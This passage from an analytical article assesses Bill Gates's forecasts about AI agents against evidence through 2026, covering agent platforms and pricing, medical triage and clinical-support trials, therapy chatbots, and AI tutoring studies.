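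This is consistent with Gates's claim, which was only that people would be able to make apps this way. Release and download counts also leave out an important category, the small programs that people ask agents to make for their own use, such as a running tracker or a garden planner, and have no reason to publish. But the finding does count against the idea that easier coding would by itself upend the software industry, since the number of apps people install has hardly kept pace with releases.

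Gates also called agents "the next platform," meaning that developers would build on them as they now build on Windows or Android. OpenAI has begun to make this possible. According to Shipper, developers can now offer full apps inside ChatGPT, which lists them in a directory and recommends them during conversations. If many people come to use apps this way, apps will still exist, but people will stop choosing one for each task.

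### Who competes and who pays

Gates seems to have changed his mind about competition during 2023. In May he told a conference that "one company" would create the personal agent, and that the winner would combine profits then spread across separate businesses into one. By November he thought no single company would dominate.

The November version of Gates's forecast looks better so far. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Instinct all offer personal agents, and OpenClaw is a free alternative. But Muse has an early lead in shopping. It placed 53% of the orders made by AI agents around Black Friday, according to data from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reported by The Agile Brand Guide. AI agents place so few orders in total that one popular new product could change the ranking.

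The price of using Dots has fallen quickly. When Dots launched in September 2026, a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Altman told Ortiz that the feature used a lot of computing power. On December 2 OpenAI added Dots to the $20 Plus plan at no extra cost, and Ortiz reports that the company credited more efficient models. The free version of ChatGPT still does not include Dots, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists only paid plans. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Altman has said to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday."

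Muse is free for ordinary use. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale, and to charge users for more computing or more advanced models.

Gates thought that some agents would be free and supported by ads, but that people would pay for most of them, which would give companies a reason to make agents serve the user and not an advertiser. Dots fits this prediction, but Muse is funded neither by ads nor by its users, because the seller pays, and only after a sale.

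A fee on sales is better for users than advertising in one way, because Meta earns nothing by showing them products they don't buy. But it gives Meta a reason to encourage them to buy more products, or more expensive ones. If some shops pay higher fees than others, or refuse to pay, Meta will also profit from an agent that favors the shops that pay the most. A user who asks Muse for the best camera may be unable to tell whether the fee affected the answer.

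Low prices may not last, either. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centers and other investments in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Only part of that spending was for Muse. In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S links the agent's costs to Zuckerberg's wish to make money from it sooner.

Gates predicted that search advertising, social networking, shopping and productivity software would become one business. Companies are moving into one another's markets. Meta wants a share of shopping, and OpenAI offers office software, a way to pay and, since February 2026, ads for some ChatGPT users. But Meta still earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter, and most of the income from its Muse agent is only planned. Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually bring in more per American user than the "several hundreds of dollars annually" that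 Meta's apps earn now.

### Wide use and displacement on the four-step scale

Asking AI for information or product advice has passed the third step of the scale, wide use. Letting an agent act for the user has not reached that step, and the use of apps, shops and search sites shows little sign of shrinking.

| Claim | Is it in wide use? | Has it displaced what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| One request in everyday language takes the place of choosing an app | No | No |
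| An agent reads the reviews, recommends a product and places the order | Advice yes, orders no | No |
| Agents replace search sites | AI answers yes, many of them on Google | No, though people click fewer links |
| Agents replace many shopping sites | No | No |
| Agents replace word processors and spreadsheets | Not as a replacement | No sign of it in subscriptions |
| People make and publish an app by describing it | Growing, but no good count of non-programmers | The claim does not require it |
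| Search advertising, social networking, shopping and productivity software become one business | No | No |
| Many companies compete, none dominates, and agents become very inexpensive | Competition and low prices yes, wide use no | The claim does not require it |

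## What AI has changed in health care and education

Gates was most excited that agents would help people who can't afford a therapist or a private tutor, or who never get to see a doctor. Chatbots now offer medical advice, emotional support and homework help to almost anyone online, often for free. But people have benefited less than one would expect from the models' test scores, partly because a patient or student has to know what to ask and what to do with the answer.

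Gates expected health agents to arrive later than others, so slow adoption in medicine does not count against the forecast.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In May 2026, 29% of American adults told the health research organization KFF (2026) that they used AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. In a March 2026 KFF poll, nearly one in five of those who used AI this way said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a health professional.

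Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether AI helps people decide how urgently someone needs care. In their randomized trial, 1,298 members of the public worked through scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Some participants used one of three AI models. The others could use any other method, and most chose a search engine.

The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). People using a search engine did better, at more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models were less accurate at recommending what to do next, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. They were right about 56% of the time on their own,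 while people using them were right about 44% of the time, no better than people without AI.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives several reasons. People often didn't know which details to mention, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad. For example, two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

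The models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much, since the old models already named the right condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A newer model would need to be better at getting those facts from the patient, as doctors do by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which doctors had reached their final diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

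### Newer models and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or access to insurance. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In one asthma case, the chatbot mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting.

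The "more than half" figure is weaker than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the test, ChatGPT Health also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

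Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four scenarios on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the models could answer in their own words, 50% were not urgent enough, but all of those told the patient to get care the same day. That may still be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe, but it is a smaller mistake than telling them to wait a day or two. Many of the answers also said when to go to the emergency department and listed danger signs to check for, which the patient could have responded to in a real conversation.

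Neither group tested the models with real patients, so their results can't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues found.

An agent that already knew the patient might close part of that gap. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). These users no longer have to remember every diagnosis and prescription, but they still have to mention new details, such as that tonight's headache came on suddenly. The feature comes close to the personal knowledge Gates described, but it is meant to inform people rather than act for them. In November OpenAI introduced agents that can operate health care software, but it offers them to health care organizations, not patients, according to *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

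### An AI that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

Gates also expected agents to help health workers make decisions, and he thought this would matter most in poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. It checks the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold until a yellow alert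 prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the reviewers saw only the written records, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

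During the first month, officers who saw red alerts left almost as many of the problems uncorrected as colleagues who did not see the alerts. Penda then coached its officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, and they began to act on more of the alerts.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. However, some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so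 the difference could be due to chance.

Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR. The potential benefit is still worth pursuing because the AI model costs only 4 cents per patient. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, avoiding one failure costs about $8 in model fees, excluding the cost of building the tool and coaching staff. The Gates Foundation, Gates's charity, funded the trial.

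Officers might have gained more from the AI if they had followed its advice more often. A panel of experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet officers followed a fifth of the alerts in full and ignored nearly a quarter. The panel thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

Clinicians also risk following the AI too readily. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

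AI Consult can only help patients who have reached a clinic. Gates was also thinking of people who never see a doctor, and the Penda studies did not test whether AI could bring care to them.

### Therapy from a chatbot

In early 2026, 16% of American adults said they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). The figure includes anyone who asked even one question about anxiety, so the share who use a chatbot as a therapist is presumably much smaller.

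The best evidence that AI can provide something like therapy comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for that purpose at Dartmouth College. In 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list. Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, much more than those of people on the waiting list.

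These are large effects, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people got no help, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist. Dartmouth staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger. Such monitoring would be expensive for a product with millions of users, and a low price was a large part of Gates's forecast.

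General chatbots rely mostly on automatic safeguards. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT Health is meant to direct people at high risk to the 988 crisis line, but the Mount Sinai researchers found that its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves.

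Some states have restricted AI therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, although licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada prohibited companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but bars companies from targeting ads based on what users tell the chatbots, which addresses a concern Gates raised in his post.

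These laws probably affect products like Therabot more than ChatGPT, because a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy can still talk to people about their problems. Specialized products were already struggling. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting federal approval. Gates expected agents "well trained in mental health" to make therapy affordable, but so far people mostly get this kind of help from chatbots not designed for therapy.

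### What became of Khanmigo

In 2023, Gates called Khanmigo the state of the art in AI tutoring. The nonprofit Khan Academy built it to help students with their questions without giving away the answers.

University of Toronto researcher Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in a Tennessee school district. They randomly assigned low-performing students from 18 middle schools either to Khan Academy or to a mix of other math programs and small-group lessons with a teacher. By the second year, the Khan Academy students were making faster progress in math, but the researchers doubted that the AI was responsible, the education news site Chalkbeat reported. Students used Khanmigo on only about a third of the days they spent on Khan Academy, and many of those who used it sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answer.

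Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had reached a similar conclusion. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help, which most never do. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan later denied that AI tutoring had failed but acknowledged that the first version did not change learning as much as many at Khan Academy had hoped.

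Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to prompt students to explain how they arrived at an answer. The tutor also receives information about which skills each student has mastered, so it can suggest reviewing an earlier topic, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* (2026). In Gates's terms, Khanmigo has become less like a bot and more like an agent, because it makes suggestions without being asked and uses information about the student. Khan Academy planned to bring the new version to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026, so results from a full school year are not yet available.

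### Why some AI tutors help and others do harm

Relying too much on an AI tutor can leave students worse off than not using it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4, or no AI, while they practiced math. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had hints written by teachers and instructions not to reveal the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher.

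Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practiced with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, probably because they had relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. The tutoring version avoided most of this harm but did not raise exam scores. In 2026, Gates worried that AI may weaken learning.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had much better results with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in class, and they learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tutor led them through a planned lesson one step at a time, using solutions the instructors had written. But Harvard students are unusually motivated, and the trial covered only two lessons.

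Oreopoulos and colleagues then tried to get ordinary middle schoolers to engage with AI, in the same Tennessee district where most had made little use of Khanmigo. This time the chatbot appeared automatically, and students had to answer correctly before they could move on. According to Chalkbeat, students with the chatbot worked more slowly but made fewer mistakes. A week later, without AI, they were slightly more likely than other students to solve similar problems.

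Gates imagined a tutor that would use Minecraft to teach geometry to a child who loves the game. Such personalization may help, but these trials suggest that withholding the answer and requiring the student to respond matter more. Outside a supervised lesson, though, a student can still get the answer from an ordinary chatbot.

Gates promised a tutor only to "everyone who wants it", so the many students who don't want one don't count against his forecast. Oreopoulos says the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student. But the children who most need extra help are often not keen, and a human tutor's main advantage for them may be that a person is harder to ignore than software.

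### Health and tutoring on the four-step scale

None of these claims has a deadline, and all of them could come true without AI displacing doctors, therapists or teachers. The table counts a chatbot toward a claim if it does the job Gates described, even if it is not yet an agent in his sense.

| Claim | Does the ability exist? | Is it reliable? | Is it in wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents help patients with basic triage and advice | Yes, mostly as chatbots that know little about the patient | Not in the public's hands, though the main trial used 2024 models | Growing; 29% of US adults ask AI at least monthly |
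| Agents help health workers make decisions | Yes | Partly; fewer errors, but no proven benefit to patients | Unclear |
| Mental health agents make therapy much cheaper and easier to get | Partly; one good trial, with staff supervision | Not shown | No |
| Any student who wants one-on-one tutoring can have it, and teachers keep their jobs | Yes | Partly; it depends on the tutor's design and the student's effort | The claim does not require it |
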